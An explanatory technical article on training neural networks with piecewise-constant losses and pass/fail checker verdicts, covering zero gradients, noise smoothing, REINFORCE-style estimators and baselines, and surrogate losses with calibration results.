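# Training neural networks on piecewise-constant losses and correct-or-incorrect feedback

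## Why a correct-or-incorrect loss gives no gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers until the function's outputs are good. The standard training method needs a measure of error that changes gradually as the numbers change, but many natural measures don't. A program that runs submitted code against its tests, a script that compares an answer with a key, and a person who marks a proof right or wrong all return one of two results. We call any such program, person or rule a checker, and its answer, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, the verdict. A score built from verdicts stays exactly the same under almost every small change to the network, so it gives the standard method no direction in which to change the numbers. Researchers have found several ways around this, which differ mostly in what they use in place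 of the missing direction.

### Weights, loss and backpropagation

Each stage of a typical network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through some simple nonlinear function. The weights determine what the whole chain computes, and a large model can have tens of billions of them. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on a set of examples, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little against its own slope,

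w ← w − η · ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, describes deep learning as little more than this step, repeated until the error on the training examples is small. To save computation, each step normally uses a batch, a subsample of the examples, in place of the full set.

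Backpropagation is the algorithm that finds all those slopes at once. A forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts at the loss and works towards the input, multiplying at each operation by that operation's own slope. If the loss L depends on a value h, h depends on a score s, and s depends on a weight w, the chain rule gives

dL/dw = dL/dh × dh/ds × ds/dw.

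Cho (2025) points out in *Machine Learning* that the work of computing the gradient grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX do this work automatically. The result is a product, so if any factor is zero, the whole product is zero.

### The staircase

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, averaged over the examples. Cho introduces it as perhaps the most obvious loss. On a batch of B examples, it can only be 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on up to 1. Accuracy is one minus the loss, so it changes in the same steps.

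For example, a classifier with one weight w might output "yes" when w·x exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for three inputs, 0.5, 1 and 2. The classifier classifies the input 2 correctly when w exceeds 0.5, the input 1 when w exceeds 1, and the input 0.5 when w exceeds 2.

| Weight w | Inputs answered correctly | Accuracy | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none | 0 | 1 |
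| above 0.5, up to 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| above 1, up to 2 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| above 2 | 0.5, 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose training starts at w = 0.8. The three products are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, so one answer in three is correct. The table shows that w should increase, but the loss is 2/3 at 0.79, 0.8 and 0.81, and its derivative at 0.8 is zero. Gradient descent therefore subtracts η times zero, and w stays at 0.8 whatever the learning rate. The loss falls only if w increases by more than 0.2.

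A loss is piecewise constant if weight space divides into plateaus, regions where the loss does not change, with jumps between them. The jumps occur at isolated points when there is one weight, and along surfaces that separate the plateaus when there are more. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single yes-or-no unit with one weight and one offset, applied to the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Three inputs allow eight patterns of yes and no, but the unit can produce only six of them. Its two-dimensional weight space therefore divides into six regions, and every setting within a region gives the same answers.

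Bernstein writes that the gradient of the zero-one loss is "either zero or undefined". *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), an introduction to neural networks, calls the loss useless for gradient descent, which would stay at its starting point. Cho concludes that the only way to minimize the loss directly is to try many weight settings and keep the best. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) notes that finding the fewest possible errors is NP-hard even for a linear classifier.

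A bigger batch makes the steps smaller, but the derivative of the measured accuracy is still zero between them. Suppose 1,000 inputs spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 replace the three inputs. Each step is now only 0.001 high, the steps are closer together, and moving w from 0.79 to 0.81 turns about 21 wrong answers into right ones. Measuring the accuracy at both points would show a clear upward trend. Backpropagation at w = 0.8 would still return zero, because it averages 1,000 separate slopes and each of them is zero.

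### Why the zero is exact

For the input x = 1 at w = 0.8, the chain rule multiplies three slopes. The score w·x has slope x = 1 with respect to the weight. The hard step outputs 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 if not, and it is flat at 0.8, so its slope is 0. The loss is one minus the step, so its slope is −1. The gradient is the product, −1 × 0 × 1 = 0. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes more generally that comparison operators such as "greater than" and "less than" have a well-defined derivative almost everywhere, but that this derivative is uninformative and blocks backpropagation.

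The zero gradient is the true derivative of the loss at almost all inputs, not a software limitation that a better library could fix. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied a small programming language with constants, input variables, basic functions and if-then-else statements. They proved that automatic differentiation of any program in it gives the true derivative at almost all inputs, provided the basic functions are piecewise analytic (smooth in pieces, with well-behaved borders) and come with suitable derivatives of their own. They know of no basic function in practical use that breaks the first condition. For an if-statement, the system differentiates the branch that the condition selects, but not the condition itself. The zero-one loss for one example amounts to "if w·x > 1 then 0, else 1". The weight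 appears only in the condition, and both branches are constants, so the computed gradient is zero.

Automatic differentiation libraries return a gradient of zero for piecewise-constant functions. The JAX documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* shows an example in which 3.2 is rounded to 3.0 and the gradient of the rounding is 0.0. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library uses the true derivative where one exists and, where none exists but the function has a value, fills one in by continuity. The slope is zero on both sides of a step's edge, so this rule gives zero there too. Training runs normally and without a warning, but the weights do not change.

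### Kinks and very small slopes

Neural networks train even though they contain many functions that lack a derivative at some point. The most common is ReLU, which outputs max(0, u). It is flat for negative u and rises with slope 1 for positive u, so it has a corner at zero but no jump. *Optimization for ML*, a set of course slides by Royer, lists ReLU and the hard step as examples of nonsmooth functions, with the caution that nonsmooth does not mean discontinuous.

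Suppose that, in the running example, the loss on each input is not 0 or 1 but its shortfall, the amount by which w·x falls below 1, or zero if w·x reaches 1. At w = 0.8 the shortfalls are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the average shortfall has slope −(0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = −0.5, so gradient descent raises w. At w = 1 the input 1 drops out of the sum and the slope jumps from −1/2 to −1/6. The derivative doesn't exist at that point, but gradient descent can use the slope on either side or any value between them. For ReLU at zero, the libraries return 0, and Lee and colleagues show that any other number would be equally acceptable. Kinks do affect training, though they don't stop the weights from moving. According to *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024), they turn the usual training rule for convex losses into the subgradient method, and treating it as ordinary gradient descent gives a poor understanding of how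 training behaves.

A very small slope is a different problem from a zero slope. Suppose we replace the hard step with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−u/σ)), where u = w·x − 1 and σ = 0.01. At w = 0.8 and x = 1 its slope is about 0.0000002, which is still positive, so multiplying it by ten million gives a usable step in the right direction (rounding error permitting). Deep networks run into small slopes when the backward pass multiplies many factors smaller than one. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and a better choice of nonlinear function can fix it. Some papers, including *0/1 Deep Neural Networks via Block Coordinate Descent* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), use the same name for networks built from hard steps, which is a little unfortunate because rescaling can't help when the slope is exactly zero.

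Mathematicians have substitutes for the gradient at points where it does not exist, but these don't help with a staircase loss. The simplest is the subgradient, which Royer defines for convex functions. A number g is a subgradient of L at w if L(z) ≥ L(w) + g·(z − w) for every z, which means that a straight line of slope g through the point (w, L(w)) stays on or below the whole curve. At w = 0.8, the loss is 2/3. The loss is also 2/3 at z = 0.6, so g must be zero or positive. But the loss is 0 at z = 3, so g must also be about −0.3 or lower. No number meets both conditions, so the loss has no subgradient at w = 0.8.

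The Clarke subdifferential applies to nonconvex functions, but they must be locally Lipschitz. This means that near any point, the difference between two values is at most some constant times the distance between the two inputs. A function with a jump does not meet this condition. Between w = 1 and w = 1.001, the example's loss falls by 1/3, a ratio of about 333. Between 1 and 1.000001 the ratio is about 333,000, and it keeps growing as the inputs get closer, so no constant works for all such pairs. Le (2026), in *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, gives this as the reason why neither Clarke's construction nor the related conservative gradient applies to losses with jumps. Even if Clarke's construction were used here, it would give only zero, because it is built from the limits of gradients at nearby points, and near a jump in a staircase those are all zero.

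### Where the discreteness sits

In the example, the hard step comes immediately before the loss. It can also come earlier, and its position determines which parameters can still get a nonzero gradient from the chain rule.

When the all-or-nothing step is in the checker, the network still produces a continuous number or a list of scores, and backpropagation can compute how each score changes with the weights. In the example, w·x has slopes 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three inputs at any value of w. The chain rule fails to give a useful gradient only because its final factor, the derivative of the mark with respect to the score, is zero wherever it is defined. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* observes that the margin, which is the score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the right answer, varies continuously and is positive exactly when the answer is right. Exact-match checkers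 are stricter than thresholds. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* writes a test of equality between two numbers as the product of two steps, one for "at least" and one for "at most". The result is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, so an answer that is slightly off gets the same mark as one that is far off.

Sampling a language model's output breaks the chain of derivatives between the loss and the weights. The model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random and continues from there. The probabilities are smooth functions of the weights. So is the log-probability of a whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and backpropagation can compute its gradient. But the drawn token is a discrete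 choice that can't change by a small amount, so the chain would break here even if the checker graded answers on a smooth scale. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the output is then a piecewise-constant function of the weights, because the top choice stays the same until another token overtakes it.

Ordinary training on existing text avoids the problem because it never samples. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* explains, the context always comes from the data, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The problem arises when the model has to produce its own answer for someone to mark. PyTorch silently returns a zero gradient for rounding, but it marks random operations as non-differentiable and stops with an error if the backward pass reaches one.

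Some networks contain hard steps by design, often because they are efficient to run in hardware. Ergen and colleagues consider a network whose hidden units each output a fixed amount if their weighted input is at least zero, and zero otherwise. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs. If the network is trained with a smooth loss, that loss is smooth in the final layer's weights and in the amounts the units output, but piecewise constant in the weights that feed the units, so the slopes for those weights are zero. Gradient descent would therefore train the final layer while leaving the weights that feed the hidden units at their random starting values. The loss might well fall for a while anyway, which makes the fault easy to miss.

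Rounded weights behave in a similar way. Many networks store weights at full precision and compute with rounded copies to save memory and time. The loss can have a slope with respect to the rounded copy, but rounding is flat between jumps, so the stored weight gets no gradient. Very small changes to the stored weights often have no effect. In a test with 8-bit rounding, Le found that 99.5% of pairs of tiny perturbations gave identical losses. Hard routing, where one part of the network picks which of several sub-networks handles an input, works like an if-statement. The chosen sub-network's weights get gradients, but the numbers that made the choice get none through it. Le also notes that crossing one of these internal thresholds may not change the result, since a hidden unit can flip without changing the final loss.

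A single system can block the gradient in several places. If a language model has rounded weights and samples an answer for a checker to mark, the rounding, the sampling and the marking each block the gradient, and fixing one leaves the other two.

### Two meanings of "gradient-free", and what a method can use

People use "gradient-free" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that the loss has no useful gradient, although backpropagation through the network still works. Training on sampled answers is an example, because the correct-or-incorrect verdict can't be differentiated but can scale the gradient of the answer's log-probability. At other times they mean that training uses no backpropagation at all. The training procedure then changes the weights, runs the network forward, and uses the score to select which changes to keep.

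Backpropagation needs more memory than a method that only runs the network forward, because it has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass. PyTorch's inference mode makes forward-only runs faster by skipping the record-keeping that backpropagation needs. A method can avoid backpropagation and still use the details of every layer. Zhang and colleagues train networks of hard steps this way, without computing a gradient through the steps. They give every layer's inputs and outputs their own variables, add a penalty when those variables disagree with the weights, and then solve for one group at a time while holding the rest fixed. Most of these smaller problems can be solved with an exact formula.

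What a method can do therefore depends on its access to the checker and to the model. At a minimum, the checker gives a verdict on each output submitted to it. A verdict of "incorrect" reveals more when there are fewer possible answers. In the yes-or-no example, rejecting "no" reveals that the right answer is "yes", but when a question has millions of possible answers, the same verdict rules out only one. Someone who has the correct answer, or who can read the checker's rule, can write a smoother loss that rewards getting close. Someone who has only verdicts must either search or average the verdicts over random choices, which can produce a slope where a single network has none. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) illustrates this averaging with a staircase, where a single network sits on one stair and a spread of networks covers the whole flight.

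A user with full access to the model can run the backward pass and read a gradient for every weight. A user with less access may still be able to set the weights and run the network forward, which is enough for any method that compares scores. A user who can see only the outputs cannot train the weights, and can only draw several answers, submit each to the checker and keep one that passes.

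## How averaging over random choices produces a slope

A step function is flat at almost every single point, but its average over a spread of points is not. Suppose the loss is 1 when a weight w is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Instead of running the network at w itself, draw a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and run the network at w + σε. The number σ is the perturbation size, which sets how far the draws spread. Each run still gives a loss of exactly 0 or 1. The average over many runs is the probability of landing below the jump,

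F(w) = P(w + σε < 1) = Φ((1 − w)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. This average is the smoothed loss. It falls gradually from 1 to 0 as w increases, and equals 0.5 at the jump. Its derivative is

F′(w) = −φ((1 − w)/σ)/σ,

where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x. At distance d from the jump, on either side, the slope has magnitude φ(d/σ)/σ, which is never zero.

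For a staircase loss, the slope is the sum of one such term per jump, each multiplied by the jump's height. In the example of the classifier with three inputs, the loss drops by 1/3 at w = 0.5, 1 and 2. At w = 0.8 backpropagation returned zero, but with σ = 0.2 the smoothed loss has a slope of about −0.62, so gradient descent raises w. About a third of that slope comes from the jump at 0.5, which w has already passed. As w moves further above 0.5, fewer of the perturbed copies fall back below it, so the smoothed loss keeps decreasing as w gains a safety margin over that jump, as well as when it approaches the next one.

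The idea is older than neural network training. Ermoliev, Norkin and Wets (1995), in *The Minimization of Discontinuous Functions*, trace such averages to work by Steklov in 1907. They cite Gupal and Norkin (1977), in *Algorithm for the minimization of discontinuous functions*, for the use of these averages in minimising functions with jumps. The 1995 paper's examples of jumps include set-up costs and control systems that behave differently before and after an accident.

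The slope depends on the shape of the noise. Steklov's averages use uniform noise, which is equally likely to land anywhere in a box. If the box has width α, the averaged step is a straight ramp of slope −1/α with a corner at each end, and it is flat beyond the corners. Ermoliev and colleagues note that when the original function jumps, one round of uniform averaging can't guarantee a derivative everywhere, but a second round can. With any noise of limited range, the average stays flat wherever no jump is within that range. Gaussian noise has no such limit, but far from a jump the slope it produces can be too small to be useful.

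### The log-derivative identity

The formula for F′ requires the location of the jump, which is unavailable during training. A training program can only try values and compute the loss at each one. The log-derivative identity turns these trials into an estimate of the slope.

Let z be the random quantity, p_w(z) its probability when the weights are w, and f(z) the resulting loss. Suppose for now that z has finitely many possible values. Then:

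1. ∇E[f(z)] = ∇ Σ f(z) p_w(z), by the definition of an average.
2. This equals Σ f(z) ∇p_w(z), because f(z) is a fixed number once z is given, and only the probabilities depend on w.
3. Multiplying and dividing by p_w(z) gives Σ p_w(z) f(z) ∇p_w(z)/p_w(z).
4. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p/p, so this is Σ p_w(z) f(z) ∇log p_w(z).
5. That sum is again an average, E[f(z) ∇log p_w(z)].

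These steps never differentiate f, so it can be a staircase, a compiler or a person's opinion, as long as w affects it only through z. With continuous noise, integrals replace the sums and the density has to vary smoothly with w. Uniform noise fails this condition. Its density is constant inside the box, so the last line would give zero even on the ramp.

The identity lets us estimate the gradient by drawing z, measuring f(z), and multiplying it by ∇log p_w(z). The result is called the score-function estimator, and a single draw gives an unbiased estimate, meaning it is right on average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of training rules on it, called REINFORCE, and proved that their average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of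 reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the estimator from step 4 alone, which they regard as a trivial fact of calculus.

For Gaussian noise on a weight, log p_w(z) is a constant minus (z − w)²/(2σ²). Its derivative with respect to w is (z − w)/σ², or ε/σ, so the estimate from one draw is

f(w + σε) · ε/σ.

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) derives the same formula for any number of weights by a change of variable. It was the working paper for Nesterov and Spokoiny's 2017 article of the same title.

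Suppose w = 0 and σ = 1 in the single-step example. A draw of ε = −0.6 lands below the jump, so the loss is 1 and the estimate is −0.6. A draw of 0.4 also has loss 1 and gives +0.4, which has the wrong sign. A draw of 1.3 lands beyond the jump, so the loss and the estimate are both 0. If the loss were 1 everywhere, the positive and negative estimates would average to 0. Here, draws above 1 give 0 instead of a positive estimate, so the average is F′(0) ≈ −0.24.

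### Baselines

Most of those draws are wasted on cancelling each other. The remedy is to subtract a fixed number b, the baseline, from every loss before multiplying:

(f(z) − b) · ∇log p_w(z).

Subtracting b doesn't change the average. It removes b · E[∇log p_w(z)], which by the same algebra equals b · Σ ∇p_w(z) = b · ∇ Σ p_w(z). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Williams proves this for any baseline that does not depend on the current draw, but a baseline that uses the draw's own result can introduce a bias.

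A natural choice for b is the loss at the unperturbed weights, which is 1 in the example. The draws −0.6 and 0.4 now contribute nothing, and the draw 1.3 contributes (0 − 1) × 1.3 = −1.3. Every nonzero contribution now has the correct sign. The standard deviation of a single estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.58. Using the average loss, 0.84, as the baseline lowers it to 0.49, and using the best possible baseline here, 0.60, lowers it to 0.43. Williams notes that the minimum-variance baseline is generally not the mean and is harder to estimate. He cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which the minimum-variance baseline sped up convergence only slightly, so the mean is usually good enough.

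### Choosing the perturbation size

With w = 0, the jump is at distance d = 1, and the usefulness of the estimate depends heavily on σ. The last two columns of the table show roughly how many draws must be averaged for the typical error to be as small as the slope.

| σ | Size of slope | Share of draws beyond the jump | Draws needed, no baseline | Draws needed, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.003% | 56 million | 32,000 |
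| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.3% | 300 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 16% | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 31% | 3 | 3 |

The slope is greatest at σ = d. The logarithm of φ(d/σ)/σ is −d²/(2σ²) − log σ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to σ is d²/σ³ − 1/σ, which is zero when σ = d. Doubling σ from this value reduces the slope by about a quarter, but dividing it by four reduces the slope by more than 99%. At σ = 0.25, the baseline cuts the number of draws needed by a factor of more than a thousand, but 32,000 are still needed because only about one draw in 32,000 crosses the jump. The smoothed loss still has a slope there, but finding it by sampling is impractical.

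Real networks are also sensitive to σ. In Le's test with 8-bit rounding, almost all pairs of perturbations tied at a size of 0.00001, but only 0.04% tied at 0.001. Such a test takes little compute and can rule out a σ that is much too small, but it can't confirm that σ is right, because unequal losses may still not give a useful update direction.

Nobody knows d in advance, and it differs from jump to jump. One approach is to start with a large σ and reduce it as training proceeds. Another is to learn σ along with w. Williams derives a rule for doing this in a unit that outputs a Gaussian random number. When a draw does better than recent draws, the rule shrinks σ if the draw lies within one σ of the centre and widens σ if it lies further out. In his simulations, this narrowed the search once the centre had reached the top of a hill. But when rewards were never negative and he used no baseline,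 σ could shrink to zero before the centre had reached any hilltop, which left the search stuck.

Small σ causes a second problem, because the smoothed loss then bends sharply near each jump. Applying the identity twice gives the second derivative,

F″(w) = E[f(w + σε)(ε² − 1)]/σ².

If f always lies between −1 and 1, this can't exceed E[ε² + 1]/σ² = 2/σ² in size. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) proves the bound for any number of weights and credits it to Nesterov and Spokoiny. The bound doesn't require f to be smooth, so it covers losses built from correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Moving the weights by a distance s therefore changes the gradient by at most 2s/σ². The usual safe learning rate is the reciprocal of the bound, σ²/2, which is 0.0000005 for σ = 0.001. Cho and Han note that successful runs on language models use rates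 at least a thousand times larger. They attribute this to the bound describing the worst direction in weight space, whereas the curvature along random perturbations is mostly close to average, though they haven't measured that curvature for the models in their experiments.

The factor 1/σ² is unavoidable. In the single-step example the maximum curvature is 0.24/σ², and Le shows that averaging any isolated jump over a small radius produces curvature of that order. Because of this curvature, treating the smoothed loss as a straight line over a step of length s gives an error of order s²/σ². If s and σ shrink in proportion, this error bound stays the same, so Le's analysis keeps the noise fixed and shrinks only the steps. By the same reasoning, a schedule that also reduces σ would have to shrink the steps faster than σ.

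### When the smoothed loss prefers the wrong weights

A larger σ makes the slope easier to estimate but moves the smoothed loss further from the original loss. If the original loss is Lipschitz with constant L, Nesterov proves that the two differ by at most σL√n, where n is the number of weights. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, by Lin, Zheng and Jordan, also assumes a Lipschitz loss for its guarantees. Neither result covers a loss built from correct-or-incorrect verdicts, because such a loss has jumps and therefore no finite L. Just above the jump at w = 1, the original loss is 0 but the smoothed loss is almost 0.5, however small σ is.

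The gap can also change which weights look best. Suppose a network with one weight answers ten questions. It gets all ten right when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, six right when w is between 3 and 7, and none right anywhere else. The true loss is 0 in the narrow region and 0.4 in the wide one. The smoothed loss at the centre of each region is:

| σ | Narrow region, w = 0 | Wide region, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
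| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

At σ = 0.5, most perturbed copies of the perfect network land outside its narrow region and fail every question. The ranking of the two networks flips at σ ≈ 0.12. Above that, the network that gets four questions wrong has the lower smoothed loss, so a perfect optimiser would select it, and more draws would only make that outcome more certain. This can be useful if the weights will be rounded afterwards, because rounding could move the perfect network out of its narrow region.

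This bias disappears as σ shrinks to zero, under a condition given by Ermoliev and colleagues. At each jump the loss must take its lower value, and that value must be the limit of values at nearby points where the loss is continuous. If near-minimisers of the averaged losses converge to a point as the noise shrinks, that point minimises the original loss. The condition rules out a loss that is 1 everywhere except at one setting, since noise would hit that setting with probability zero. The theorem assumes that the near-minimisers have been found at each σ, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Le cautions that, at any fixed σ, a small gradient of the averaged loss does not show that the weights are near a minimum of the original loss.

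### Noise in the weights and noise in the outputs

In the identity, z can be any random quantity whose probabilities depend on w. So far z has been the perturbed weights, but it can also be the network's answer. Suppose the yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = w·x − 1 is its score, instead of comparing u with zero. For the input x = 1 at w = 0.8, p is about 0.45. The correct answer is "yes", so p is also the pass rate, the probability that a sampled answer is judged correct. Each verdict is still 0 or 1, but the pass rate has slope p(1 − p)x, about 0.25, with respect to w.

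The estimator recovers this slope from verdicts. The log-probability of "yes" has derivative (1 − p)x, and that of "no" has derivative −px. A sampled "yes" therefore contributes 1 × 0.55 and a sampled "no" contributes 0, which averages to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25. If the baseline is 0.45, a "yes" contributes 0.55 × 0.55 and a "no" contributes (−0.45) × (−0.45). Both are positive, so the update raises w whichever answer the classifier happens to give. (Since a verdict is a reward and not a loss, training moves up this slope.)

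Williams shows that sampling an answer in this way is equivalent to adding noise just before a hard threshold. If a unit outputs 1 when u + η > 0, and the noise η has a smooth distribution, then the probability of a 1 is a smooth function of u. The S-shaped curve above corresponds to one distribution for η.

Sampling answers from a language model already provides this noise. Davis and Recht write the model's pass rate on a question as the sum, over all correct answers, of the probability of producing each one. Each probability varies smoothly with the weights, so the sum does too. The sum has too many terms to compute, but the score-function estimator gives an estimate of its gradient using only sampled answers, whether each was correct, and the gradients of their log-probabilities. Policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO are built on this estimator.

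Adding noise to the weights requires only a way to set the weights, run the network and read the loss. Adding noise to the outputs also requires the gradient of the log-probability, which normally means running backpropagation through the network. Williams describes this combination for networks whose only random part is the output. The verdict scales the update, and the backward pass computes how each weight affected the answer's probability. This computation uses the network's known structure, whereas perturbing the weights estimates their effects by trial.

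Averaging over noise in the outputs doesn't smooth the hard steps inside the network, so the weights that feed hard-threshold hidden units still get a zero gradient. Adding noise to the weights avoids this, because averaging over that noise smooths every step between the weights and the loss.

Weight noise and output noise also optimise different things. Weight noise improves the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of a network, although users normally run only the unperturbed one. Output noise improves the pass rate of the model itself, with no extra smoothing bias, provided users sample from the model in the same way as in training. If they always take its most probable answer instead, the score they get again differs from the one that was optimised. For example, as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the classifier's pass rate under sampling rises by only two percentage points, but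 its most probable answer changes from "no", which is always wrong, to "yes", which is always right.

The slope of the pass rate can also nearly vanish, because its size, p(1 − p)x, is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain of either answer. If it is nearly certain of the wrong one, almost every sample fails, and without a baseline a failed sample produces no update. Davis and Recht conclude that training on correct answers can't make progress if neither the model nor its developer can produce any. Becoming certain too early is also a risk. Williams discusses a simple two-choice version of the rule, with no baseline, which always ends up choosing one option permanently. The average update favours the better option at every step, but the rule has some chance of settling on the worse one if that option is sometimes rewarded too, as might happen with an unreliable checker.

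## Replacing the checker with a differentiable loss

To get around a piecewise-constant loss, developers most often minimise a surrogate loss, which is a different loss that does have a slope. They do this when they have the correct answers, as when they train a classifier on labelled examples or a language model on existing text. If they have only a checker, they must build a surrogate some other way.

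### Cross-entropy and hinge loss

For a yes-or-no classifier, the usual surrogates depend on the margin m, the signed score that is positive when the answer is right. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, write the losses on one example as:

- zero-one loss: 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- cross-entropy (log loss): ln(1 + e^(−m))

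Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer. Here p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which gives the formula in the list. Training a language model on existing text minimises the same quantity token by token.

| Margin | Zero-one loss (slope) | Hinge loss (slope) | Cross-entropy (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 (0) | 3 (−1) | 2.13 (−0.88) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0.5 (−1) | 0.47 (−0.38) |
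| 3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.05 (−0.05) |

At a margin of 0.5 the answer is already right, but both surrogate losses still decrease as the margin grows. The hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of 1, while cross-entropy keeps decreasing, more and more slowly. In the three-input classifier example, the margins at w = 0.8 are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6. The average hinge loss has slope −1.17 with respect to w and the average cross-entropy has slope −0.53, so gradient descent on either one raises w.

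Both losses also give an upper bound on the error rate. The hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, and neither is cross-entropy divided by ln 2. An average hinge loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 5% on the same examples, and an average cross-entropy of 0.05 guarantees at most about 7%.

### What calibration guarantees

The ceiling doesn't help when the best achievable loss is large, for example because identical inputs have different labels. If 70% of the cases with input x are labelled "yes", the best possible answer for x is "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when minimising a surrogate leads to that best answer.

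Let η be the share of "yes" labels at x and φ the surrogate. A score s then costs, on average,

ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η except 1/2, the lowest expected loss when s is zero or has the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest over all s. Hinge loss and cross-entropy both meet this condition at η = 0.7. The expected hinge loss has a minimum of 0.6, at s = 1, and is at least 1 for any s ≤ 0. The expected cross-entropy has a minimum of 0.61, at s ≈ 0.85, and is at least 0.69 for any s ≤ 0.

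For a convex surrogate φ, minimising the expected loss favours the more likely answer if and only if φ has a negative derivative at zero. The hinge loss meets this condition because its only corner is at 1. Bartlett and colleagues give a convex, decreasing loss that fails because its corner is at zero. It equals e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. When the positive answer has probability η = 0.4, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0, which favours neither answer.

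If a surrogate is calibrated, driving its average down to the lowest possible value does the same for the error rate. How fast the error rate falls depends on the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error, the gap between its error rate and the best possible one, is never more than its excess hinge loss. For cross-entropy, the bound is weaker and grows with the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows up to about 14 percentage points of excess error. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that smooth surrogates based on the margin all share this square-root rate near zero.

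### Limited models, outliers and finite data

The 2006 theorem assumes that the learner can choose any function and can average over the whole population. A real network can represent only some functions, and minimizing a surrogate loss can then produce a classifier that is usually wrong. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with inputs on a line. 90% of inputs lie at 0.01, labelled "yes", or at −0.01, labelled "no". The remaining 10% lie at 1, labelled "no", or at −1, labelled "yes". If the score is w·x, any positive w gets 90% right. But raising w slightly from zero lowers the hinge loss on each input near zero by only a hundredth as much as it raises the loss on each distant one, so the average loss goes up. The average is lowest at w = −1, where the classifier gets 90% wrong.

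Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss can fail this badly, however small the error rate of the best linear classifier. The worst case is less severe if most inputs are well away from the boundary. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of them on the correct side of its boundary and at least a distance M from it. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most ν(1 + 1/M), and no convex loss can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two. For ν = 0.1 and M = 0.5, the bound is 30%.

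Such failures depend on the model as well as on the convexity of the loss, which often gets the blame. Long and Servedio showed that for any rate of label flips, however low, there is a set of points in the plane on which a linear model trained with a convex loss does no better than chance. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, found that the same losses recover the best classifier on this data with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a linear model. A deep network is much more flexible than a linear model, so these examples probably overstate its risk of failing this way.

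Outliers do less damage in ordinary data. Nguyen and Sanner plot 300 points, a tenth of them outliers. The best line makes 39 errors, while the lines found by minimising squared, logistic and hinge losses each make at least 61, because these losses penalise a wrong answer more the farther it is from the boundary.

Zhong also points out that calibration describes a limit and gives no guarantee for an approximate minimiser learned from a finite sample. The dissertation's alternative bounds apply to a stated model class, such as linear models or networks with one hidden layer. The bounds include a correction that grows when the class can fit each input separately but not all of them together.

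### What a verdict leaves out

All these losses require the correct answer, which is a bigger obstacle for anyone who has only a checker. Cross-entropy, for example, uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but a rejection identifies that answer only when there are two possible answers.

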